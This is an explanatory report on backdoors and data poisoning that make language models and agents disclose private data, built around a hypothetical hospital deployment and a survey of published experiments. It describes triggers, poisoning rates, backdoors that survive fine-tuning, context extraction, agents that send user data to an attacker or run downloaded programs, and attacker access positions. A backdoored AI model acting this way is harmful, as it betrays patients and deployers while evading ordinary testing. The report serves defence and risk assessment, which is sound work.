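# Backdoors that make commercial language models disclose private information

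## What a backdoor is and what private information a model can reach

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained or built into the model and that stays dormant until a particular feature, the trigger, appears in the input. The trigger may be a word, a phrase or a topic. Without it, the model answers as its buyers expect. Research on backdoors in neural networks goes back to 2017, when Gu and colleagues taught an image classifier to mislabel any picture that carried a small added patch, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025). Organisations now connect language models to medical, financial, legal and government records, so a backdoor can make a model disclose someone's private records.

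### From training to deployment

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, used to predict what comes next in a text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers set the weights in stages, often carried out by different organisations.

In pretraining, the first stage, a provider (the organisation that trains a model and supplies it to others) gathers a very large amount of text, much of it scraped from the web, and adjusts the model's weights until it predicts the next token well. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. Providers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, first with examples of good answers and then, often, with reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of output that human raters prefer. A deployer, an organisation that builds a service on the provider's model, may fine-tune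 the model again on its own data. The model the deployer starts from is its base model, even if the provider has already fine-tuned it.

A deployed model's weights usually stay fixed, but its context, which is everything the model reads when answering, changes from one request to the next. The context begins with the deployer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, followed by the conversation and any documents. Many deployers add retrieval, in which software looks up relevant passages in a database and places them in the context. Some also give the model tools, so that its output can send an email or update a record. A model that uses tools this way is called an agent.

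A hypothetical hospital network buys a base model from a provider, fine-tunes it on 5,000 messages that patients have sent to its clinics, connects it to patient records so that it can look up prescriptions and test results, and lets it send referrals to specialists. The parts of this system are ordinary. *Assort Health Launches AI Agent to Automate End-to-End Referral Conversion* (Pennic, August 2026), for example, describes a commercial agent that processes specialty referrals, matches patients with providers and books the appointments. The hospital controls its fine-tuning and deployment, but it can see very little of what happened to the model before the purchase. A backdoor planted during that earlier period would already be in the model when the hospital first gave it patient data.

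### A backdoor about capital cities

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, built a harmless backdoor to test a way of recovering triggers from the weights alone. Khilar fine-tuned small open models to name 171 capital cities. Many of the training questions included a suggested answer. For example, the user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that it is probably Quito. The ordinary training examples taught the model to reply "Lima" regardless. In one example in eight, Khilar put a short phrase in front of the question and changed the target answer to whatever the user had suggested, right or wrong. After training, the model answered "Lima" unless the phrase came before the question, in which case it answered "Quito".

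Training favours any pattern that fits the examples. Here the pattern was "give the true capital, except after this phrase", and because the phrase never occurs in ordinary questions, learning the exception barely affected performance on them. Khilar also included decoy phrases that shared part of the trigger's wording but were paired with the true answer, so a cruder pattern, such as agreeing with the user after any odd opening, would not have fit the training examples.

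The attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the backdoor does what the attacker wanted. Khilar ran 96 triggered prompts and counted those on which the model gave the user's wrong suggestion as its answer. For a working backdoor, the rate was close to 1.00. Clean accuracy, Khilar's term for accuracy on untriggered inputs, is the share of normal prompts that the model answers correctly. It was about 0.88, or roughly 84 of 96, the same as it would have been without the backdoor. An attacker needs both to be high. If the model became noticeably worse at its ordinary work, the owner would investigate or replace it.

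Ordinary testing measures only how accurate the model is without the trigger phrase. If a tester asks a thousand more questions about capitals, the model will again get about 88% right, and the tester will learn nothing about the phrase. Guessing the phrase is impractical because the main model in Khilar's experiments has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows nearly six billion billion sequences of four tokens. An attacker can also choose a trigger that users are unlikely to type by chance. NIST's definition of a trojan, a near-synonym for a backdoor, requires the trigger to be rare in normal operation so that users don't grow suspicious.

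Khilar's models had at most about a billion parameters and the task was artificial, but the same pattern appears in larger models with a more worrying behaviour. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), researchers planted data-stealing backdoors in agents built on models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. In every configuration, the backdoors worked on more than 94% of queries that contained a trigger, while scores on MT-Bench, a standard test of conversational quality, fell by less than 1%. On 5,000 general queries, triggers of two or more words went off by accident at most about 0.3% of the time. A hospital that ran several thousand trial messages before launch might therefore see a few odd replies, and would probably attribute them to the errors that all language models make.

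A trigger can look like ordinary text, so a defender who screens inputs only for gibberish would miss some triggers. In *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2023) used people's names as triggers in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Their backdoor gave each chosen name the same internal representation as the words "a person", so that the model no longer linked the name to a face. They did this to protect the people named, which shows that backdoors can be used to protect privacy as well as to violate it.

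### Where private information sits

Even with a working trigger, a backdoor can disclose only information that the model, or the code that runs it, can reach. For the hospital, that means information in five places.

A model's weights are one source of private information. Training can store text in them that the model later reproduces, which researchers call memorisation. Recovering such text by querying the model is called training-data extraction. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to diagnose disease, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. The models improved at diagnosis but also regenerated 3,192 items of protected health information from those records. The researchers read 200 outputs by hand and found 98 further cases of potentially sensitive material, such as family relationships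 and treatment details, that fell outside the standard definitions. The hospital's 5,000 messages are a smaller and different dataset, so the Yale figure can't be applied directly to them. It does show that memorisation can be a concern when a model is fine-tuned on thousands of real records.

Information in the context never has to enter the weights. The context includes the patient's question, the earlier conversation, the system prompt and any documents that the hospital's software has supplied. Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, separate this supplied context from memorised training data, and their experiments show how easily an audit can confuse the two. They tried to extract real email addresses and phone numbers from models trained on the Enron company's emails, and they counted an item as leaked only if it was not in the model's input at that moment.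 In their main experiment, this rule excluded 29% to 53% of the raw matches, because the model could have copied those items from its input. The remedy also depends on the source of the leak, because retraining does not stop leaks from the context and tighter document permissions do not stop leaks from the weights.

The retrieval database supplies passages to the model's context, and in the hospital's case it holds the patient records. The model reads only the passages that the search returns (two per turn in the system that Khaderi and colleagues tested), so a single reply exposes a small part of the database, but repeated requests can expose more. NIST notes that just by asking, a user can sometimes get database rows or document text that the deployer meant the model to summarise. The model can reach at most what the search software has permission to open. If the software runs with the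 hospital's credentials instead of the individual patient's, that includes every record in the system.

Agents add memory and tools. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) points to the long-term memory features in ChatGPT and Gemini, which carry information about a user from one session to the next. A stored memory can leak even if the model never repeats it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) varied which of a user's stored memories were in the context and tested whether the output revealed that a particular one, such as a pregnancy, was present. Tools can also carry information out. A backdoored chatbot without tools can disclose a record only to whoever reads its reply. The hospital's model can send referrals, which routinely carry patient data outside the hospital. An innocent patient might then set off the backdoor by mentioning the trigger topic, while the data goes to someone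 else.

The last place a model can reach private information is in other users' requests that it is processing at the same time. Servers commonly run several users' requests through a model together, as a batch, to make full use of expensive hardware, and the results should never mix. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) shows that altering a model's architecture, meaning the layout of its computations rather than its weights, can give a triggered request the output intended for another user in the same batch. Küchler and colleagues also scanned models on Hugging Face, a public model library, and found more than 200 in which a method of rounding numbers to save computation accidentally let some information cross between requests. Such a leak could expose a patient's question to a stranger even if the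 hospital's search permissions were set correctly.

Research has covered these places unevenly. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 92% dealt with memorised training data or cryptographic protection of users' chats. The remaining 8% covered leaks through agents and their context, along with two other kinds of incident. The review covers privacy research in general, not backdoors in particular, but a hospital deploying an agent should expect to find much more published evidence about the weights than about what the agent does with its tools.

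A base model finished last year cannot contain messages that patients wrote this year. If the hospital neither fine-tuned the model on those messages nor connected it to the records, a backdoor could reveal only the hospital information in the current conversation and the system prompt, though the model might still invent a convincing record. Models can also attach genuine details to the wrong person, a fault that NIST reports in studies of extraction. NIST advises deployers to design systems on the assumption that a model with access to sensitive data may leak it.

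### Memorisation, prompt injection and jailbreaks

A language model can disclose private data without a backdoor. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 family-medicine patients. When they gave it the sort of details found in an appointment reminder, 95.9% of its outputs contained verbatim text from the training notes. Details that an acquaintance might know, such as age and occupation, revealed very little. The 95.9% figure overstates the harm, since 36% of the matching text was template wording, but the model also revealed sensitive diagnoses, including HIV and abortion. Unlike a backdoor, this memorisation is unintended and has no secret trigger, so anyone with the right background details can extract the text. A backdoor may still give an attacker a more reliable way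 to extract memorised text.

Prompt injection needs no change to the model either. The attacker places malicious instructions in the input, and they take effect because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. The attacker may type them or hide them in a document that the model will later read. At the hospital, this could be an incoming letter containing an instruction to forward the patient's history to an outside address. The attacker has to state the request in the letter, whereas a backdoor trigger can be meaningless in itself because training has already tied it to the behaviour. Deleting the letter ends the injection, but a backdoor stays in the model and the next trigger can activate it.

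A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's refusals by exploiting a weakness the developers failed to remove, whereas a backdoor is a weakness that somebody added on purpose. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to recover copyrighted books from four commercial models of 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of a Harry Potter novel without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until they were jailbroken. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then produced 95.8% of the book, but GPT-4.1 produced only 4.0% because it refused to continue after the first chapter. The jailbreaks gave access to text that the models had already memorised.

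A backdoor can overlap with other kinds of attack. NIST describes poisoning, the planting of malicious training data, that creates a backdoor whose trigger phrase works as a universal jailbreak. A backdoor and an injected instruction may also look identical to a hospital using the model, since either can make a patient's record appear in a reply where it does not belong. Running the same input and documents through an unrelated base model could help the hospital tell them apart. An injected instruction will often work there too, but a backdoor trigger should have no effect unless the second model came from the same poisoned source.

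## Who could plant a backdoor and what access they would need

To obtain the hospital's patient records through a backdoor, an attacker has to plant it and later collect what it discloses. These steps can be months apart and require different kinds of access. Someone who posts text on a public website may influence a model's training, but can't collect the hospital's records without a way to query its assistant or make the assistant send data out. A temporary clerk with a login can query the assistant, but has no influence over how the provider trained it.

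### Planting and collecting

Wang and Luan (2026) make a similar distinction in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey of attacks on machine learning. They class poisoning as an attack that runs from data to model, and training-data extraction as one that runs from model to data. A backdoor that discloses private data runs in both directions. They also cite evidence that poisoning can make a model much more vulnerable to membership inference, which uses a model's outputs to work out whether a particular record was in its training data.

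The simplest way for an attacker to collect private data is to query the model that was trained on it. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), the attacker supplies a poisoned base model, waits for a customer to fine-tune it on private data, and then queries the finished service, which requires only black-box access. The attacker has to find services that use the poisoned model, but developers often name their base model when they release their own. *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) also assumes that the victim opens its fine-tuned model to the public, but its attacker already holds a record and wants to know whether the victim trained on it. If the training data came from HIV patients, confirming that a person's record was included would disclose their diagnosis.

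Other attackers never contact the service. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* describes an attacker who publishes a backdoored model and runs a web server. When a user's question triggers the backdoor, the agent using the model looks up that user's stored details, such as name, contact information and past conversations, and sends them to the server in what looks like an ordinary web search. The server's replies can then steer the agent's actions. The attack works only if the agent can read stored user data and contact outside addresses.

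The hospital would need different defences against an attacker who queries the assistant and one who waits for an agent to send data out. Restricting the assistant to staff would keep outsiders from querying it, and blocking unknown outside addresses would stop the agent from sending them data, but neither measure would prevent the other attack. The attackers also differ in their choice of victims, because the first decides when to use the trigger, while the second gets the records of whichever patients happen to mention the trigger topic.

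### Six positions an attacker could hold

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers into four types by their access. The first can add examples to the fine-tuning data, and the second can change the weights directly. The third publishes a poisoned adapter, a small set of extra weights that a deployer adds to a base model to change its behaviour. The fourth can only upload data to a provider's fine-tuning service and look at the outputs. The survey mostly leaves out pretraining and attacks on the surrounding software, so the table below covers a wider set of attacker positions, with the hospital as the target. The last column assumes that the backdoor works and that the hospital has connected the store in question.

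| Position | What it controls | What it must know | Access needed to collect | What it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of public web text | Some pages that a provider may scrape for pretraining | Which sites providers scrape and what their filters remove | Queries to a service built on the model | Text memorised in pretraining; the system prompt and documents in the context |
| Contributor of training examples | Part of a fine-tuning dataset | The dataset's task and format | Queries to the finished service | Memorised fine-tuning records; the context |
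| Supplier of a base model or adapter | The weights it releases and the training behind them | Which deployers use them, if it plans to query | Queries, or an agent that can contact the supplier's server | The deployer's later fine-tuning records; the context; agent memory; whatever the agent can look up |
| Publisher of model code | Code that runs during fine-tuning or use | What the target data looks like, such as the format of an ID number | Queries; to steal from a batch, queries processed alongside the victim's | Fine-tuning records, including passwords; other users' requests |
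| Contractor who customises the model | The fine-tuning, and often the system prompt and tools | Little beyond what the job reveals | A user account, or an agent that can send data out | Records that arrive after the job ends, through the context, retrieval or agent memory |
| Insider at the provider | Fine-tuning data, training runs and sometimes the servers | How colleagues check data and models | A customer account, or internal logs | Text memorised in the provider's training; whatever customers place in the context |

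An attacker who plants text on the web has the weakest position. They can't be sure that a provider will use the text, and they write it before the hospital has connected the model to anything, so they can't tailor the backdoor to the hospital's database or tools. *AI Integrity* (2026) concludes that poisoning pretraining data can produce basic backdoors, with explicit triggers or simple biased outputs. A general backdoor, like the universal jailbreak that NIST describes, is therefore more plausible than one that fetches a particular patient's file. The amount of text required also affects how many people could realistically try this.

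Contributing fine-tuning examples gives an attacker more influence, because a fine-tuning dataset is smaller and shapes behaviour directly. According to Li and colleagues, researchers most often assume this kind of access. It can be harder to get than the experiments suggest, since providers draw most of their fine-tuning data from private sources. An outsider would need to get examples into a public dataset that the provider uses, or find work preparing the private data. Such work exists even at closed providers. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models. Reading prompts wouldn't by itself let a worker plant a backdoor, but a worker whose corrections or ratings go into training would have some chance to do so. A worker who wanted private data could also copy the prompts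 directly.

A supplier of base models controls everything up to the release and can test the backdoor beforehand. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) showed that an attacker who tampers with a model's weights can later reconstruct individual records from a customer's fine-tuning data. The supplier therefore doesn't need to see the hospital's 5,000 messages before the attack. Its main difficulty is that the hospital's fine-tuning changes the weights again, so the backdoor has to survive training that the supplier doesn't control.

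An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the program files that come with some downloadable models. A deployer who runs these files gives the publisher's code access to the fine-tuning process. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) demonstrates code that finds secrets such as access keys and social security numbers in the training data and makes the model memorise them. The attacker later collects them through ordinary queries, and a built-in check separates real secrets from invented ones. The victim's data stays on its own machines throughout. In the batch attack that Küchler and colleagues demonstrated, the attacker must also use the same service at the same time as the victim.

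A contractor hired to fine-tune a hospital's model has usually seen the training messages already, so a backdoor that disclosed them would add little. A backdoor would be more useful for obtaining information about patients who arrive after the contract has ended and the hospital has closed the contractor's accounts, especially if the contractor also set up the agent's tools and knows which outside addresses the agent can contact.

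An insider at the provider can affect more deployers than a contractor can, because one poisoned model may serve thousands of them. *AI Integrity* argues that AI companies watch closely for poisoned web text but may underestimate insiders who work on the later stages of training. These insiders could use simple, published techniques. The paper also says such attacks are somewhat easier to detect, because the trigger appears in plain text in the training data. That helps only if someone other than the insider checks the data, and the hospital cannot know whether anyone did.

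Stolen credentials can put an outsider in one of these trusted positions. Truffle Security's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of AI Training Data for Secrets* reports 11,496 working keys to AI companies' services in 1,210 datasets, along with credentials that could push code into widely installed software. One working key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, leaked when someone pasted code into a chatbot and the conversation ended up in a public dataset. A key that only lets its holder query a model isn't enough to plant a backdoor, but one that can publish a new version of a model or its code might be. Deployers would receive the update under a name they already trust.

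### Closed and downloadable models

A closed model stays on servers that the provider controls or approves, and customers send requests to it. The people who could realistically plant a backdoor are those who write web text, those who contribute training examples, and insiders. A contractor can customise some closed models by uploading examples to the provider's fine-tuning service, but can't edit the weights directly. Independent suppliers and code publishers are much less of a concern for a hospital that buys directly from the provider, because it doesn't download a stranger's copy of the model or run the code that comes with it. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* acknowledges that closed services with strict lists of permitted connections are less exposed to its attack.

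All six positions are realistic for downloadable models. Anyone can take a well-known model, alter it and publish the result, and Hugging Face hosted more than 500,000 open models in 2024. The attacker in the agent experiment presents the backdoored model as specialised for a particular profession, which would attract users such as a hospital looking for a free medical model. Downloading from the original developer avoids the altered copies, but not a backdoor that entered during the developer's own training.

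Downloadable models also have advantages for the defender. The hospital can examine the weights, as Khilar did to recover triggers, and can run the model on a network with no outside connection. With a closed model, it has to rely on the provider to inspect the weights. It would be hard to rank the two kinds of model on this alone, because a downloadable model exposes the hospital to more potential attackers but also gives it more ways to defend itself.

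An attacker with the right access can still fail. Li and colleagues reran several published attacks under common conditions and found that the results depended heavily on the model. Attacks that edit weights worked on earlier models but lost much of their effect on modern open ones. Earlier work had reported nearly perfect results in larger models for backdoors that carry over from one language to another, but these backdoors failed completely in the models of 1 to 4 billion parameters that Li and colleagues tested.

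### Documented incidents and laboratory demonstrations

The evidence that backdoors can disclose private data comes from researchers' attacks on their own test systems. Incidents outside the laboratory include only parts of such an attack. In the one closest to a planted backdoor, according to *AI Integrity*, someone known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1, a downloadable Chinese model, by placing malicious text in public GitHub repositories. An outsider has therefore reportedly planted a backdoor through public text, but the account describes a basic backdoor and no theft of private records.

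Some reported incidents also involve suppliers and insiders. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites press reports from 2024 about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face that could execute code. Such code attacks the computer that loads the model, so the model doesn't need to learn a hidden behaviour. The report also cites 2024 press reports that ByteDance was seeking $1.1 million in damages from an intern over an AI breach. Ordinary software has suffered similar attacks. Future of Privacy Forum's *More Parties, More Risks, More Opportunity* lists malware inserted into PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models, and the 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, an open-source library present in many systems.

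These incidents show that attackers have reached several of the positions in the table, but none is a confirmed case of a backdoor making a commercial model disclose private data. A successful attack could go unrecognised because its effects can be mistaken for memorisation or prompt injection.

An attacker may not need access to the model. In *ContextLeak* (2026), the attacker publishes a malicious tool for agents, and a user installs it by mistake. The agent then selects the tool for a task and sends its own context to the tool. The attacker has to know which agent the victim uses and what kinds of tools it accepts, but not which model the agent runs on. Replacing a suspect model with a clean one therefore might not stop the attack.

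### Moore's experiment with planted secrets

Private data can also leak on the way to the model. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports the results of sending about two million prompts containing planted secrets to AI services between July and November 2026. HD Moore is chief research officer at the security company Dragos and created Metasploit, a tool for testing whether systems can be broken into. Each prompt his team sent contained a unique web link and credentials that no legitimate system had reason to use, including working AWS keys to empty accounts. If someone tried a key, the team knew which prompt it came from, which model the prompt was meant for and which privacy setting it carried.

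Dragos found attackers stealing data from three hosting companies, which run models for customers and often didn't train those models. None of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys, and tried some of the keys within hours (KBY Technologies, *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*). Dragos said the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, because the companies were handling them at the same time (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

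Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran, so a backdoor in a model's weights cannot explain those thefts. Dragos infers that the attackers were copying requests as they entered the host's systems, but it has not confirmed the cause. In the other two breaches, attackers took some requests marked for zero data retention, which means the host is not supposed to store prompts or replies after processing them.

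Other leaks required no break-in. On an open marketplace for model access, sellers offered the lowest price, turned on request logging and collected customers' prompts. One person on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in to the team's server with them. A Chinese AI lab that Dragos doesn't name opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. Twenty-four days after the team sent one prompt, its link appeared in a workplace chat, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so the person who posted it must have had a stored copy.

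Some of this may have an innocent explanation. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes a notice that the Chinese developer MiniMax issued in response to a report from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many hosts. MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from forwarded requests and automatically opened some of them. It found no sign, in the requests it checked, that prompts or replies had otherwise reached third parties. Automatic link checking could explain a visit within seconds of a request, but not a link that turns up in a staff chat weeks later. Dragos has not said whether MiniMax is the lab in its account.

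OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says the company removed three hosts and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, each of which connects to a particular model at a particular host. Some of those withdrawals were precautionary. The tests showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether the three removed hosts are the three that Dragos found breached.

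The experiment would probably have missed a backdoor. The prompts were unlikely to contain its trigger, and even if one did, the team would have noticed only if someone used the planted secret. Its findings still matter to a hospital that rents a host to run a downloadable model, because the hospital has to trust both the model's supplier and everyone who handles the request. Dragos traced about two thousand routes that requests took, and several hundred passed through a system it couldn't identify. Running the model on the hospital's own machines would remove those intermediaries. The cheapest complete machine that Dragos lists costs $6,950. Dragos considers self-hosting worthwhile for most teams only for their most sensitive work, which would surely include patient records.

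## How a backdoor enters through training data and survives later training

If the hospital ran a model on its own machines, its requests would be kept from strangers, but a backdoor already in the weights would remain. An attacker who can only post text on the web has to get enough of it into a provider's pretraining data, and the backdoor then has to survive the training that turns the raw model into a product. Several teams have tested how hard this is by poisoning the training data of their own models.

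### How training ties a trigger to a behaviour

A single training example changes the weights very little. If many examples contain the same trigger followed by the same behaviour, the changes add up until the trigger alone produces the behaviour. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so the rest of the data does little to weaken the association.

Later training on clean data can leave the association between the trigger and the hidden behaviour intact, because training corrects only the mistakes the model makes on the examples it sees. If no clean example contains the trigger, the hidden behaviour never appears during training and is not corrected. Clean training can still weaken a backdoor by accident, because changing weights for one task can disturb other behaviour that depends on them.

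*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines when backdoors survive fine-tuning. It compares the weight changes needed for a clean task with those that would strengthen the backdoor, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. At 0.20, fine-tuning on the clean task cut the attack success rate from 100% to 70%, but at 0.60 the rate stayed at 100% because fine-tuning also maintained the backdoor. Over several rounds of fine-tuning, established types of backdoor lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness. The paper also found that fine-tuning methods designed to stop a model from forgetting earlier skills can help preserve a backdoor. The hospital might well choose such a method to keep the model's general medical knowledge.

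### A backdoor that repeats the context

Early experiments on language models mostly poisoned fine-tuning data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) instead poisoned the pretraining data and tested whether the effects lasted through later training. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then post-trained each model on clean data, first by fine-tuning it on good answers and then by preference training, which teaches the model which of two answers people prefer.

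One of their backdoors, which they called context extraction, directly concerns private data. Its trigger made the model repeat the prompt it was answering. They measured how much of the prompt appeared in whichever of ten replies revealed the most, and compared this with how much an unpoisoned model revealed when given a handwritten request meant to persuade it to disclose its prompt. After post-training, the backdoor leaked more than the handwritten request in the larger models and slightly less in the smallest one.

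The prompts in this test were public practice instructions, and the trigger was in the same message as the text to be copied. The result shows that a copying behaviour can survive post-training, but not that the hospital's model would disclose a separate system prompt or a patient record that the search software had retrieved.

Another backdoor, which made the model produce gibberish, survived post-training even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned, but one meant to make the model comply with harmful requests did not measurably survive at 0.1%.

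Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, later repeated the context-extraction test as one of ten unrelated experiments that they combined in a single pretraining run of 210 billion tokens to save money. With the trigger present, their main model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, leaked a much larger share of its prompts than a comparable unpoisoned model. The backdoor worked even in a model with 179 million parameters. However, they generated the poisoned data with the earlier team's code and tested the models straight after pretraining, without any safety training. They therefore confirmed that pretraining can plant the backdoor, but not that it survives safety training.

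### Counting documents instead of percentages

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, an attacker would have to poison 100 million tokens, or roughly 75 million words, in a dataset of 100 billion tokens, and a billion tokens in a dataset of a trillion. Zhang and colleagues thought an attacker could achieve this rate. They cited an estimate that someone could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, and calculated that this would poison up to 0.27% of one open pretraining dataset. But if attackers always needed a fixed percentage, their job would get harder as training datasets grew.

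Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that planting a backdoor in a larger model may not take more poisoned documents. They pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more clean text, as developers normally do. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to plant a backdoor whose trigger made the model produce gibberish. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text of the 13-billion-parameter model. Larger models likely needed no more poisoned documents because they learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution.

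In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a downloadable model, to follow harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack success rate. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed commercial model, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The hospital therefore shouldn't expect a large fine-tuning dataset to cancel the effect of a contractor's poisoned examples.

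Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents could plant a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, which is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could choose. They measured this before any post-training and didn't test whether more complex behaviours need more documents, so it would overstate the finding to say that 250 documents can backdoor a model of any size. They also planted a second backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German, and further clean pretraining slowly weakened it.

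### A backdoor that survived the training of an agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more complex behaviour and followed it through to a finished agent. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then post-trained the models only on clean data, using roughly 150,000 fine-tuning examples, then 9,369 preference pairs about safety, then reinforcement learning on 200 practice tasks. This produced an agent that carries out requests by writing commands for a computer to run. When the trigger appeared, the backdoored agent was meant to write a command to download a program from the attacker's server and run it.

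The team compared two triggers. One was a string of characters that doesn't occur in normal text, so the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which that company's staff could type at work. With the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent wrote the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The rate was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the smallest. With the rare string, the rate for the 4-billion-parameter agent was 10.5%.

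The file-path result shows that an attacker who writes web text could aim a backdoor at the hospital by name, although they can't tailor it to the hospital's database. Paths that were absent from the poisoned text triggered the backdoor just as often as paths that were in it, so the trigger was the company's name in general rather than memorised paths.

Post-training made the backdoor take effect more often. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote the command on an average of 30.2% of prompts, because it had not yet learned the format of agent requests. Fine-tuning taught it the format, and the figure rose to 92.0%. It was 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A low rate in the pretrained model is therefore not evidence that the finished agent is safe.

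Ordinary testing wouldn't have found the backdoor. On general benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the unpoisoned one 58.3%. On prompts without the trigger, the finished agents wrote the command in at most 0.06% of replies. Models trained without poison never wrote it.

### One attempt and 32 attempts

The 92.7% figure is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 separate replies contained the command. On a single attempt, the 4-billion-parameter agent wrote the command 50.9% of the time, ranging from 37.2% to 61.8% across three training runs that differed only in their random starting point. With the rare string, the single-attempt rate was 1.8%.

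The 32-attempt figure matters for an attacker who can query the hospital's assistant all day. If the attacker is waiting for a patient to mention the trigger by chance, the single-attempt figure is a better guide to what will happen to that patient.

Repeating the same prompt also helps less than the single-attempt success rate suggests. In one of the rare-string runs, 4.0% of single attempts worked. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 32 would work on about 73% of prompts (1 − 0.96³² ≈ 0.73), but the measured figure was 20.0%. The successes must have clustered on certain prompts, so an attacker would do better to vary the wording than to repeat one request.

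Hu and colleagues then lowered the amount of poison, using the 4-billion-parameter model and the rare string. The table gives the results after all post-training, from one training run at each poisoning rate.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned tokens out of 100 billion | Documents | Success in at least one of 32 attempts | Success in a single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | About 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
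| 0.01% | 10 million | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

At the lowest poisoning rate, the backdoor worked on about 14 of 1,000 prompts and in about 22 of 32,000 replies. The same tasks without the trigger produced no commands. The much higher figure of 92.7% came from the other trigger and 200 times as much poison. The lowest rate also scored slightly better than the middle one, probably by chance.

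These results fit poorly with the near-constant number that Souly and colleagues found. In single runs, 250 documents produced no successes at any model size. The comparison isn't exact, because documents averaged about 200 tokens in the agent experiment and about 1,680 in the gibberish experiment. But the lowest poisoning rate in the table achieved very little, even though it used slightly more poisoned text than the 250 gibberish documents contained. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, 32-attempt success was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest, each trained on a corpus suited to its size. Single runs vary too much to show a trend, but these don't support a fixed number that works everywhere. A backdoor that makes an agent do something specific probably takes far more text than one that makes a model produce gibberish.

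### From a command to a disclosure

Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the agent wrote the command. They didn't steal any data or measure whether a real company's security settings would have let the command run. If it did run, the attacker could steal private data without changing the model further, because they can replace the program on the server at any time, including with one that copies files. The hospital's agent can only look up records and send referrals, not run commands, so it couldn't carry out this particular attack.

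The finding about survival does apply to the hospital's case. Clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning all failed to remove an association that entered through pretraining text alone. The hospital's 5,000 messages are a small fraction of the clean training that this backdoor survived, so fine-tuning on them is unlikely to reliably remove a backdoor from a base model.

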